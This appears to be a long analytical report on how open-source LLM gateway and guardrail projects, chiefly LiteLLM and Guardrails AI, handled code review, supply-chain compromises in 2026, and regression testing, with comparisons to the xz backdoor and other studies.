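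| LiteLLM: guardrail skipped on whole replies | Not given | Repair only: an AI reviewer and a maintainer's merge | Reporter of issue #18363 | Months; needed two repairs |
| LiteLLM: extra check for prompt attacks never ran | Not given | Repair only: an AI reviewer, which objected | Reporter of issue #19499 | Repair still open on 22 March 2026 |
| Guardrails AI: unsafe file loading (CVE-2024-45858) | 0.2.9 up to 0.5.10 | Not identified | Not given | Not given |
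| Guardrails AI: unsafe installation of validators | Through 0.6.7 | Not identified | Not given | Not given |

In most of these flaws, a check was missing or incomplete on one path, usually while a similar path had a better one. The volunteers, the AI reviewers and the Chromium OS reviewers all tended to miss this kind of flaw. But security researchers choose what to look for, and missing permission checks are a popular target because an attacker can gain a lot from them. Less damaging mistakes may be just as common and get no publicity.

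Outsiders, including external auditors, found every LiteLLM flaw in the table that has a named finder. This supports the claim that opening the code brings in people who notice what its developers missed. The maintainers may also have found flaws, since they can fix their own discoveries without telling anyone. Most of the named finders worked for security companies and had professional reasons to look, unlike casual users who happen to read the code.

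The flaws whose first affected version is known had also been in the code only a short time when outsiders reported them. X41 found the weak sandbox within weeks, whereas many of OpenBSD's flaws took years to find. But the custom-code guardrail is less than a year old, so any flaws in it that take years to find would still be undiscovered.

The number of advisories also depends on how much attention a project gets. LiteLLM is popular, and after the March compromise it hired auditors and began paying for reports. At first it paid only for reports of supply-chain compromises and of access without a valid key, so the permission flaws that Obsidian found wouldn't have qualified. Researchers seeking payment would look harder at the key-checking code, and the resulting advisories would make that code look worse than the rest of the gateway. LiteLLM's longer list of advisories therefore isn't evidence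 that it is less safe than Guardrails AI.

The number of entries in an advisory list can differ from the number of flaws that reviewers missed. GitLab has four entries for Guardrails AI, but two concern malicious code that attackers published under the project's name, not flaws that its reviewers missed. For LiteLLM's weak sandbox, GCVE's *GHSA-3926-2JVF-FG29* (2026) preserves an advisory from 10 April that GitHub withdrew on 11 May because a second one described the same flaw. Counting both would have included the test-path flaw twice, while the production-path flaw still had no advisory of its own.

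## Maintainer approvals and malicious changes

Most flaws that pass review are honest mistakes, but projects also have to keep out code written to do harm. To do that, they depend heavily on controlling who may change and publish the software, mainly by requiring maintainer approval.

### What an approval records

When a maintainer approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the time and the version of the code. This record proves that the approval came from an account with the necessary authority, but it would look the same if a thief had used the maintainer's credentials.

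An approval is poor evidence that anybody read the code. A maintainer who studied a change for an hour leaves the same record as one who approved it immediately. Comments are better evidence, because a precise question about a line shows that someone read at least that line. But such comments were rare in most of the GitHub projects that Thompson studied.

Even a careful approval covers only the code in the repository, while most users install a package. PyPI doesn't check that an uploaded package matches the project's public code, so anyone with permission to upload can publish code that no reviewer has seen. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, gives LiteLLM's compromise in March 2026 as an example of this mismatch.

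### Controls on merging and publishing

Branch protection rules on GitHub restrict changes to an important branch of the code, usually the main one. A project can require every change to arrive as a pull request, pass tests and be approved by someone other than its author. It can also prevent anyone from erasing earlier changes. Unless the project has set GitHub to cancel old approvals when a pull request changes, an author can get approval for a harmless change and then add something else before the merge. Administrators can also switch the rules off.

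Some projects similarly require one person to start a release and a second to approve it. This limits the damage one careless or dishonest employee can do. It helps against an outsider only if stealing the second person's identity takes a separate effort.

A project can sign its finished package with a secret key, which lets users check that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature does not show that the package was safe when it was signed. LiteLLM began signing its server images in March 2026.

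With trusted publishing, projects no longer need a permanent password to upload packages to PyPI. A project tells PyPI which repository and which workflow (an automated job on GitHub) may publish its package. When that workflow runs, GitHub confirms its identity to PyPI, which issues a credential that expires within minutes. A stolen permanent password works until somebody cancels it. In September 2025, attackers altered workflows in many repositories to send themselves the PyPI passwords stored there. According to PyPI (2025), the attackers obtained some passwords but don't appear to have used them on PyPI. PyPI cancelled the affected passwords.

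With trusted publishing, PyPI can also show a signed statement of which workflow produced a package. According to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM, users who check this statement can notice a release that didn't come through the usual workflow. The report advises projects to require a person to approve each run of the publishing workflow.

### What the standards ask for

OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, scores public projects from 0 to 10 on each of a range of security practices. For branch protection, a project earns its first points by preventing anyone from deleting the main branch or rewriting its history. It earns more by requiring one approval before a change is merged, then passing tests, then two approvals. For full marks, the rules must also apply to administrators, and old approvals must lapse when the code changes.

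A separate check tests whether someone reviewed each of roughly the last 30 changes. Scorecard deducts seven of the ten points for one unreviewed change by a person and the other three for a second. But it counts a change as reviewed if someone other than its author merged it, so a project can get full marks even if nobody read the changes. According to its documentation, a project with one active developer can't realistically have every change reviewed.

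SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard from the same foundation. Its source track, added in version 1.2, has four levels:

| Level | What the project must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep its code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve the history of its branches and issue a record of how each revision came about |
| 3 | Enforce its own stated rules continuously on protected branches |
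| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on those branches |

The records let an outsider check what the rules were when a change was merged, while a Scorecard result describes the project only at the time the tool ran. But "two trusted people" still means two accounts that the project has given authority, and neither standard can show how carefully anyone read the change.

SLSA also has a build track, which calls for a signed record of how a package was built and from what source. After the March compromise, LiteLLM added Scorecard and its companion program Allstar, which monitors for settings that violate a chosen policy. LiteLLM also planned to publish SLSA build records.

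### How much published code had a review

*Are Your Dependencies Code Reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2023) measured how much of the code that reaches users had been reviewed. The study covered the ten latest updates to each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries: PyPI, npm, Crates.io (for the language Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby).

Their tool compared each published update with the previous version and traced the changed lines to the project's repository. It then looked for evidence that someone other than the author had reviewed those changes. This is a stricter measure of review coverage than counting reviewed pull requests, because it starts from the code users install.

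About a fifth of the updates (20.1%) contained at least one file that the tool couldn't trace to the repository. Many of these files were harmless, such as code generated during the build or files a developer had included by accident. A malicious file would have been hard to pick out among them, and a user who treated every untraceable file as an attack would get so many false alarms that they would soon stop checking.

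In 52.5% of the updates that the tool could trace across the four registries, reviewers had covered only some of the changed code. Only 9% of packages had full coverage in every update studied. Updates tended to have either high or low coverage, which suggests that some projects review nearly everything and others review very little.

The figures don't show what the unreviewed code did. A project that skips review only for version number changes takes much less risk than one that skips it for an urgent fix to key checking, but both would count as partly reviewed. Even when all the code was reviewed, the reviews may have been poor. The popular packages in this study probably had more reviewers available than the average package.

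### LiteLLM, March 2026

The first of three compromises in 2026 began with Trivy, an open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities that LiteLLM's build system ran. On 19 March, a group called TeamPCP used an automated account belonging to Trivy to publish a malicious version of the scanner, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on a companion tool, so developers who requested a specific older version weren't necessarily safe.

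LiteLLM hadn't pinned the version of the Trivy scanner that it used. The scanner also shared an environment with the rest of the build system, where permanent passwords for PyPI and the image registries were stored (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The malicious scanner could therefore read passwords it didn't need.

On 24 March, the attackers used what they had stolen to upload two versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Both contained a program that collected users' passwords and keys. Dholakia and Jaffer reported that no malicious code had reached the main branch, so people reading the public repository would not have found the program. Even flawless approvals there would not have protected anyone who installed the two versions.

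The company says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's report on LiteLLM gives a much longer time: 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report from a user, and 2 hours 32 minutes until PyPI quarantined the project. PyPI's figure is easier to believe, and not only because PyPI runs the index. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while LiteLLM's normal rate is around 1,700 a minute. At that rate, people would have downloaded only 68,000 copies of any version in 40 minutes. (Many downloads come from automated systems, so the number of victims was probably far below 119,000.)

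Users whose systems always fetched the latest version were exposed. Pinning an earlier version protected other users, including those running LiteLLM's official server image.

After the attack, LiteLLM compared its previous 20 PyPI versions with the corresponding code and found that they all matched. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches, pinned the versions of the tools in its GitHub workflows, and adopted trusted publishing and a separate release repository. Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the attack, because there would have been no permanent PyPI password for the scanner to steal.

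### Guardrails AI, May 2026

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version (0.10.1) of Guardrails AI. Security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

The attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub access token, a credential that lets programs act as that person. According to Gurucul, a security company, the maintainers' advisory says the attacker used the token to start workflows in several of the project's repositories. The published accounts mention no need for a second person's approval. If the project required such approval for releases, the requirement didn't prevent this one.

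OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the malicious package to TeamPCP and a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. The package stole credentials and then tried to spread to every other package those credentials could be used to publish. The worm reached more than 170 npm packages the same day. One employee's lost token can therefore endanger users of projects the employee doesn't know about.

The maintainers reported seeing no requests to their servers from the malicious version, 0.10.1, and no evidence that anyone had taken user data through their systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because malware normally sends stolen data to the attacker's servers. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to replace all credentials on the affected machine and check their GitHub account for unfamiliar workflows. Version 0.10.2 is clean. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) rates the compromise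 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

LiteLLM's second compromise is more troubling because the company had rebuilt its release process to prevent another one. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced it to 27 May, when someone mistakenly committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key for an experimental system that let AI agents open pull requests. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

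On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the experimental system and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of the LiteLLM organisation. The system only needed enough access to open pull requests, but the token gave full control over every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it required no further proof of identity. The attacker then used workflows in internal repositories to steal the tokens of two engineers with maintainer privileges.

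The separate release repository, one of the improvements made after March, initially blocked the attacker. The attacker proposed a change that would make the repository fetch the package from a malicious source, but couldn't get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to disable the approval requirement and pushed the change.

Publishing a release still required two accounts. Normally, one had to be a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, which an outsider with stolen tokens couldn't easily have used. Earlier that week, however, the company had temporarily relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, also reported that the attackers used stolen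 tokens to push and approve the packages.

LiteLLM had relaxed the rule because it was issuing releases and repairs to older versions more often. For most of October, it was also publishing everything twice, once for the public and once for paying customers who were receiving an urgent security fix in private. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, LiteLLM (2026) says that for three weeks its release engineers spent most of their time on repairs to older versions. The change is understandable, because a rule that requires a particular device in a particular room is very inconvenient under those conditions.

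Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate identities to avoid leaving obvious traces. Keeping the device requirement might therefore only have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change to the settings, but that would at least have given someone a chance to notice.

The pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The signature gave no protection because LiteLLM's own pipeline had applied it. Trusted publishing didn't help either, because PyPI was meant to accept packages from that workflow and the attacker controlled what the workflow published.

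LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC. PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23, but the server images stayed up until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers using the private enterprise release weren't affected.

The staff then removed all but one account from their GitHub organisation and began cancelling every credential the company had. They replaced the signing key on 23 October. From 15 November, LiteLLM used "keyless" signing, which verifies the workflow's identity at the time of signing, so there is no stored key to steal. This is an improvement, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release, because the attacker had taken over the real workflow.

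LiteLLM later published *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses why the hardening done after March failed to prevent the new compromise and what the company had changed. The chain of events suggests that confirming an exposed key has been cancelled and giving experimental systems much weaker tokens matter more than a better signature.

### Controls that fail together

The times in the table run from publication.

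| Release | Control | Did it hold? | Discovery | Off PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Secrecy of the upload passwords | No, a malicious scanner could read them | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Guardrails AI 0.10.1 | Secrecy of an employee's token | No, the attacker stole it | About 2 h | Not given |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Approval rule on the release repository | Until the attacker disabled it with an owner's token | About 1 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min |
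| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Two people for each release | No, the attacker used two stolen identities | As above | As above |

On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". It later warned that parts of that account were wrong or incomplete. The controls were separate but not independent, because a single token let the attacker disable one and steal the identities needed for the other.

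The difference is large. Suppose each of two engineers has a chance q of losing a token in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that an attacker gets both is q². Now add a chance c that an attacker gets an owner's token, which is enough by itself. The chance of a malicious release becomes

c + (1 − c)q².

If q is 2%, the chance of two independent thefts is 0.04%. If c is 1%, the total is about 1.04%, or 26 times as high. Reducing the number of owners' tokens and keeping them off experimental servers would lower that total much more than adding a third approver, which would make almost no difference.

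Scorecard's top marks for branch protection wouldn't have solved this problem, because an owner can delete a rule even if it binds administrators while in force. A SLSA source record could have shown that the protection had lapsed, but only if something checked the record before publishing and the attacker couldn't switch off that check too.

The malicious releases were discovered far sooner than most of the flaws in LiteLLM's own code. Malicious packages are easier to spot in some ways, because they do things that a gateway has no reason to do, and many researchers scan new uploads for such behavior. A missing permission check causes nothing unusual until someone exploits it. However, the short detection times for October count only from publication, when the attacker had already been inside LiteLLM's systems for 11 days.

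PyPI's report on LiteLLM recommends a "cooldown", in which users don't install any package until it is, say, three days old. That would have protected them from all three compromises. It would also delay urgent fixes unless users exempted them, and attackers now study fixes as soon as they appear. Someone still has to examine new packages during the three days. In March, concerned users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, and some of them might not have noticed anything if they had all been waiting.

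### Contributors who mean harm

In all three compromises, the attackers needed stolen credentials. An attacker can also behave like an ordinary contributor and persuade a maintainer to accept bad code.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux maintainers would approve malicious changes. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (Wu and Lu, 2021), describes small patches that appear to fix one problem while introducing another. The researchers sent a few to Linux developers under false names and without the developers' permission, intending to stop them before any faulty patch was merged.

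The affair became a public quarrel in April 2021, after another researcher at the university submitted apparently useless patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, refused further contributions from the university and proposed undoing its earlier ones. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

In a report that May, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. This is encouraging, but the test was very small. If reviewers missed one malicious patch in five, they would still stop four in a row about 41% of the time. Ignoring a patch also isn't quite the same as rejecting it for the right reason.

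The cleanup provides better evidence of how well review works. Linux developers re-examined 435 changes from the university, most of them submitted in good faith over several years. They judged 349 correct, found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, and found 25 more that later changes had already fixed. So at least 64, or about 15%, had been accepted with something wrong, though not necessarily a security flaw. The developers who re-examined the changes had a strong reason to be suspicious, which reviewers usually lack. The board also asked the university to have experienced developers check its patches before it submitted any more.

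The xz backdoor shows how a patient attacker can become a maintainer. Many Linux systems include xz, a file compression program that Lasse Collin maintained unpaid. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent their first patch, which was harmless, in October 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Tan did useful work, gained Collin's trust and became a maintainer.

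On 24 February 2024, Tan released a version containing a backdoor that could have given the attacker control of machines through a widely used remote login program. Part of the backdoor was hidden among the project's test files. Another essential part was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository couldn't have seen the whole attack. Tan was a maintainer by then, so the need for maintainer approval didn't prevent the release.

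Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while investigating why remote logins had become about half a second slower. He published the finding on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. Linux distributions quickly withdrew the affected versions, most of which hadn't yet reached their stable releases. GitHub suspended the project's accounts. Collin examined the code and issued a clean version two months later.

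Freund could investigate the slowdown because the code was public, but he wasn't reviewing xz. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have spread much further. A three-day cooldown would not have stopped the backdoor, and neither would a rule requiring one maintainer's approval. Requiring approval from both maintainers would at least have forced Tan to show Collin each change, although Collin was already short of time and had good reason to trust Tan.

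The attack on xz took more than two years, which limits how many people will attempt one like it. An attacker who used an AI model to write plausible patches and run several sympathetic-looking accounts could attempt it with much less effort. Maintainers of a project as busy as LiteLLM should probably ignore how many unfamiliar accounts support a change, because fake accounts without approval rights can still wear down a maintainer who has them.

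## What regression tests catch and miss

Maintainer approval depends on someone paying attention to every change. A regression test needs that attention mainly when someone writes it, and can then catch mistakes by people who don't know about the original fault.

A developer checks a new test by running it on the code before and after the repair. A sound test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. If it passes both times, it can't detect the fault. If it fails both times, either the test or the repair is wrong. The first run is easy to skip because even a useless test passes once the repair is in place. The pull request *Small bugfix for SERVER_ROOT_PATH* (tibor-reiss, 2025) shows that LiteLLM's checklist for contributors already made at least one test "a hard requirement" in October 2025, but the checklist doesn't include checking whether the test fails on the old code.

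Most tests check that a permitted action works, for example that a valid key gets an answer. These tests do little to protect a guardrail or permission rule, because they still pass if someone deletes it. Only a test that attempts a forbidden action and expects a refusal will fail.

LiteLLM had a fault of this kind in 2026. Administrators could limit a team, organisation or user to named tools, but the gateway ignored these limits and left every tool on the permitted servers available, according to LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* release notes. A test checking that an agent could use its permitted tools would have passed while the fault existed.

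A test that checks for a refusal can pass even when the gateway doesn't enforce the rule. If the test request contains a typo, the gateway may reject it because of the typo and keep rejecting it after someone removes the rule. A developer can guard against this by pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one that differs only in the user's role. The test should also check the stored data afterwards, since a program can return an error after making the forbidden change.

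Tests of permitted actions are still necessary because new restrictions can break things that people rely on. FutureSearch, a company that bills its users from LiteLLM's spending records, upgraded its gateway in June 2026 to get a particular fix, and its tests confirmed that the fix worked. But the new version also removed labels that callers attached to their requests, unless an administrator had allowed them, and FutureSearch's billing system used those labels to look up each task's cost.

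### One reported case out of 120

LiteLLM needed three pull requests to stop users from giving keys too much access, because several functions could write the same setting. A simplified example shows why a test for the reported case isn't enough. Suppose a gateway has four functions that can write a key, three user roles, and ten sensitive fields, such as the key's budget and its list of models. (The number of fields is illustrative.) The number of combinations is

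4 × 3 × 10 = 120.

If a researcher reports that an ordinary user can change the budget through one function, a test for that report covers only that combination of user role, setting and function. It doesn't show whether the other 119 combinations are safe.

A developer doesn't have to write 120 tests by hand. The permission policy has only 30 entries, one for each role and field, because the answer shouldn't depend on which function the user calls. A short program can go through the entries, try each one through all four functions, and compare the result with the policy. Suppose server administrators may change all ten fields, team administrators four, and ordinary users none:

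| Role | Fields it may change | Tests that expect success | Tests that expect refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server administrator | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Team administrator | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| Ordinary user | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | | 56 | 64 |

If one of the four functions has no permission check, 16 of the refusal tests fail. The 56 success tests would pass even if none of the four functions had one.

The generated tests cover only the functions on the program's list, so a fifth function would add 30 combinations that go untested until somebody adds it. It is safer for the program to read the functions from the gateway itself and fail if one is missing from the policy. The policy also has to come from someone who knows what the rules should be. A developer who fills it in by observing what the gateway currently allows will record any existing flaw as the expected result. The 120 tests also cover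 only one field at a time, and testing every pair would take another 540.

Developers can also reduce the number of places where a check could be missing. LiteLLM's *June Stability Update* attributed unreliable tool-server connections to five separate code paths, one for each sign-in method, and said the company was combining them. If all four functions in the example used one shared check, developers could get most of the coverage they need from 30 tests of that check and a few more to confirm that each function uses it.

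### Faults that passed LiteLLM's tests

LiteLLM published reports on at least eleven faults in 2026 that involved no attacker. The summaries in its *17 posts tagged with "incident-report"* suggest that six of these arose when a change to the project broke something that had worked. Five of the six changes were meant to fix or improve something else. For example, a fix to how LiteLLM worked with OpenAI's software stopped one type of request to vLLM, a program for running models, for about three hours.

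Most of the other faults appeared in situations that LiteLLM's code had never handled properly, such as a new kind of request from a coding tool. A regression test can't prevent such a fault from occurring the first time, because there was no correct behaviour to preserve.

The five most informative cases are in the table.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Test added |
|---|---|---|
| January: missing administration pages | About 4 days | Unit tests, then a test of the running server on every pull request |
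| February: connections closed while in use | About 6 days | Two tests that a connection still works after the cache drops it |
| March: credentials in guardrail logs | Unknown | None named |
| July: loss of a caching discount | 6 days in released versions | Tests that fail on the old code, then longer conversations with the real provider |
| September: uncontrolled memory growth | 16 days from merge to the repaired stable version | None named in the release notes |

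The January fault came from a change intended to fix missing pages in LiteLLM's administration website. The change accidentally removed the line that passed the address prefix to the server, so every page disappeared for companies that had set a prefix. LiteLLM had no automated test for the prefix setting and no written procedure for testing it by hand. Most tests passed because they used the default address. The company's report doesn't mention what the reviewers checked.

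Earlier problems with the setting might have prompted a test sooner. tibor-reiss had proposed a fix for its redirects in October, and another user, mateo-di, reported missing website files under the same setting, though perhaps for a different reason. Developers added the test of the running server about three weeks after the January fix.

In February, a developer tried to stop LiteLLM's gateway from leaving old connections open. The gateway kept connections in a cache and dropped them after ten minutes, or when the cache held 200 entries. The new code closed each connection as the cache dropped it. This was correct for connections to Redis, an in-memory database, because only the cache used them. But the code also closed connections to model providers that other parts of the gateway were still using. LiteLLM doesn't say what the tests or reviewers covered, but a test that finished within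 ten minutes and opened few connections would not have triggered the fault.

The tests added afterwards get a connection the same way the live gateway does, make the cache drop it, and check that the connection still works. They should therefore remain valid if someone rewrites the cache. This is particularly useful during LiteLLM's move to Rust, since tests tied to the old Python functions won't protect the new code.

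The March fault exposed callers' credentials in logs when a custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result and the logging code didn't remove the private parts. LiteLLM published the cause and told users to upgrade, but didn't mention a new test or review in its report. A simple refusal test could send a request containing a dummy credential through such a guardrail, then search for the credential everywhere the gateway sends its records, because the same mistake can occur in several places. In Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates*, the company reported more repairs to keep personal and payment data out of spending and debugging logs.

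LiteLLM's account of the July fault is the most useful because it describes what the reviewers saw. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had begun to insert standing instructions in the middle of conversations. Some older models rejected requests in this format when accessed through Amazon's Bedrock service. A customer wrote a patch that moved the instructions to the beginning, and LiteLLM adopted it.

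The developers tested the patch with single requests and saw that the error was gone. But Anthropic charges only a tenth of the usual price for text its models have already processed, as long as everything before that text is unchanged. The patch moved new instructions to the beginning, which made the provider process the whole conversation again about once every three turns. The single-request tests couldn't reveal this because they had no earlier turns to reuse.

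The human reviewer saw a small patch with passing tests and no explanation of why Claude Code had started sending these requests. The AI reviewers didn't notice the effect on caching either. A customer reported the fault after seeing its bills rise. LiteLLM had no automated test or monitoring that measured how much text came from the cache, and every request had returned a correct answer. In another case, the drug company Pfizer traced a fault that cut its gateway's throughput by about 48% without any failed requests, according to a summary in LiteLLM's *Moyai is now open source*.

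The July repair took several steps. Three pull requests came out on 10 July: the first stopped moving the instructions, the second resumed it for the older models that needed it, and the third stopped it for two newer models that the second had missed. Ten days later, the developers merged a similar correction for Google's and Microsoft's services. LiteLLM now requires developers to reproduce a fault with the customer's actual application and understand its cause before they merge a repair. The rule is sensible but will be hard to follow for hundreds of repairs a month.

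The September fault came from one line in pull request #38133, merged on 24 August. The line passed the gateway's record of failed attempts through an existing function that hides credentials. That function worked for the data it was written for, but this record contained a reference to the list of earlier records. Each new copy included all the previous ones, so the record roughly doubled in size with every retry, and ten retries would make it about 1,000 times larger. One process at a customer's site reached 61 gigabytes.

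The customer's servers crashed only because its model provider kept failing while Redis was also unreachable. Few developers would think to test both failures together. LiteLLM had added a weekly load test after the July fault, but the test used working providers and would probably have missed this crash.

Someone had already filed a ticket about growth in the same code three days before LiteLLM declared the version stable. CodSpeed's *fix(router): isolate and bound retry previous_models metadata* describes a change that an outside contributor had proposed much earlier, probably around the start of April judging by its number. The proposal's title closely matches the repair, which gives each request its own record and keeps only the last four attempts, according to LiteLLM's *v1.100.1* release notes. The faulty version still had a shared record with no limit, so either the maintainers never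 merged the proposal or a later change undid it.

### Merging with some checks failing

A regression test prevents a fault only if developers respond when it fails. The pull request that added the January test, yuneng-jiang's *[Infra] Add Server Root Test to GitHub Actions* (2026), was merged by its author when 14 of 25 checks had passed. Greptile's AI reviewer had judged the pull request safe because it changed no application code, so this merge was probably harmless. A few checks also hadn't passed when LiteLLM merged the repair for the guardrail that skipped complete replies.

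LiteLLM's pull request template shows that its developers expected some tests to fail. At the time, it described 50 to 55 passing tests as stable "with minor issues", 45 to 49 as acceptable but needing attention, and 40 or fewer as unstable. Even for the unstable range, the only instructions were to be careful and assess the risk.

The number of passing tests is a poor basis for deciding what to merge. Suppose a project has 55 tests, three of which already fail for unrelated reasons, and a change breaks the only test that checks whether the guardrail runs. The number of passing tests falls from 52 to 51, which is still in the best category. A short list of tests that must always pass would work better, and GitHub can enforce one through branch protection.

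Some changes didn't get the full set of tests. yuneng-jiang explained that LiteLLM's normal automated tests didn't run on pull requests from outside the team, which made regressions in the address setting hard to catch. The new test ran on all pull requests. Projects have good reason to be careful about running strangers' code on machines that hold passwords, but many tests don't need passwords.

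LiteLLM has since made its results easier to check. In August, it opened a public dashboard listing the tests that ran on each recent release. For one release candidate, all 677 tests that ran passed. This is better evidence than a count on a pull request because users can see which features the tests covered, though they still have to work out which tests are missing.

### The promise of zero regressions

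In May 2026, LiteLLM's stated goal was "minimal regressions" in each stable release, with tests covering 70% of the code in the five files where regressions were most common, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *May Townhall Updates*. In mid-June it went further and committed to having no reported regressions by its 29 August release. It also promised to close 20 reported bugs in core functions, address the causes of faults in three major components, and publish a progress report with the release.

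The caching fault reached users on 4 July, less than three weeks after the promise. The change behind the September fault was merged five days before the deadline, and the affected version became stable a week after the deadline. The September fault shows that LiteLLM still had regressions, but the two faults don't show whether it had fewer overall.

The August update appeared two days before the deadline and reported 375 bug fixes, but left out how many regressions users had reported and whether LiteLLM had met its target. LiteLLM's list of posts up to 23 November contains no separate progress report for 29 August, though the company also tracked the work in a public GitHub issue. The number of fixes rose from 94 in June to 583 in September, but that isn't enough to tell whether LiteLLM met its target, because the number also rises when developers create bugs faster.

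LiteLLM gave more attention to end-to-end coverage, the share of the product with tests that run the whole system. Its *July Townhall Updates* reported that 309 of 427 customer journeys (ways customers use the gateway), or 72%, had such tests, and set a target of 95% by the end of the month. The August update reported coverage for 70% of endpoints, the addresses where the gateway accepts requests. The two figures count different things, so they don't show that coverage fell. The titles of later updates give 83.5% in September and 88.4% in October.

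This is probably progress, because tests that run the whole gateway are more likely to catch faults like those in February and July than tests of isolated functions are. But a customer journey usually consists of permitted actions, so LiteLLM could test all 427 journeys without checking whether an ordinary user can do something reserved for administrators. Six of its 38 security fixes in July were for guardrail bypasses, and 25 of its 79 in August tightened access control, so it needs many tests of what users should not be able to do.

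Asked in August whether it was clearing its backlog of issues and pull requests, the company answered that "we need to resource open source better" and said it was hiring engineers to maintain the repository.

### How well coverage predicts faults

Programmers more often use "coverage" to mean the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. Weak tests can still have high coverage, because a line can run without any test checking its result. Coverage also doesn't measure whether necessary code is missing. If a function lacks a permission check, the tests can cover 100% of its lines without anyone noticing the omission.

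In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured how many artificial faults each set caught. Sets with higher coverage caught more faults, largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. In *Code Coverage and Postrelease Defects*, Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017) studied real bugs in 100 large open-source Java projects and found no significant relationship between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release.

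The second result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because popular projects may have both better tests and more users to report bugs. Neither study was specifically about security. Low coverage is still a useful warning, since tests can't catch a fault in code they never run. But LiteLLM's rise in test coverage from 70% to 88.4% doesn't mean that the number of faults reaching users fell by a similar amount.

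### How often security repairs have tests

There is little direct evidence on how many security repairs include a sound regression test. *Vul4J* (Bui, Scandariato and Ferreyra, 2022), a collection of Java vulnerabilities built for research on automatic repair, gives the best indication. The researchers started with 912 vulnerabilities and ran each project's tests on the code before and after the repair, looking for a test that failed before it and passed after it. When they couldn't find one, they tried to write one.

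The researchers ended up with 79 vulnerabilities that such a test could reproduce, about 9% of those they started with. The share of repairs that originally came with a sound test could be higher, because old programs often no longer build or run, or lower, because the researchers wrote the tests for some of the 79 themselves. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers supply a sound test, but it suggests that an outsider who wants to confirm an old repair will often have no working test to run.

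A test that triggers a flaw also shows attackers how to trigger it, so developers may want to leave the test out until users have upgraded. They then risk forgetting to add it.

### Incomplete repairs and variants

A fix can pass its own test and still leave part of the flaw in place. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and that about 5% harmed the software in some other way. If the 7% applied to LiteLLM's 79 security fixes in August, five or six would have been incomplete. The true rate could be higher, because researchers can identify an incomplete fix only after someone discovers what it missed.

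An earlier study of bugs in general found a higher rate. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes to released versions of four operating systems and judged at least 15% to 24% of them wrong. Developers who had never worked on the files involved made more than a quarter of the incorrect fixes. This agrees with the finding from Chromium OS that reviewers catch more flaws in code they know.

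In June 2026, a LiteLLM user reported that a guardrail meant only to hide personal data in logs was also altering the replies people received. The developers closed the report the next day with a change to how the guardrail handled requests. A tutorial by the vendor WiLine later showed replies still being altered. A test that reproduced the reported problem would have failed on the supposedly repaired code.

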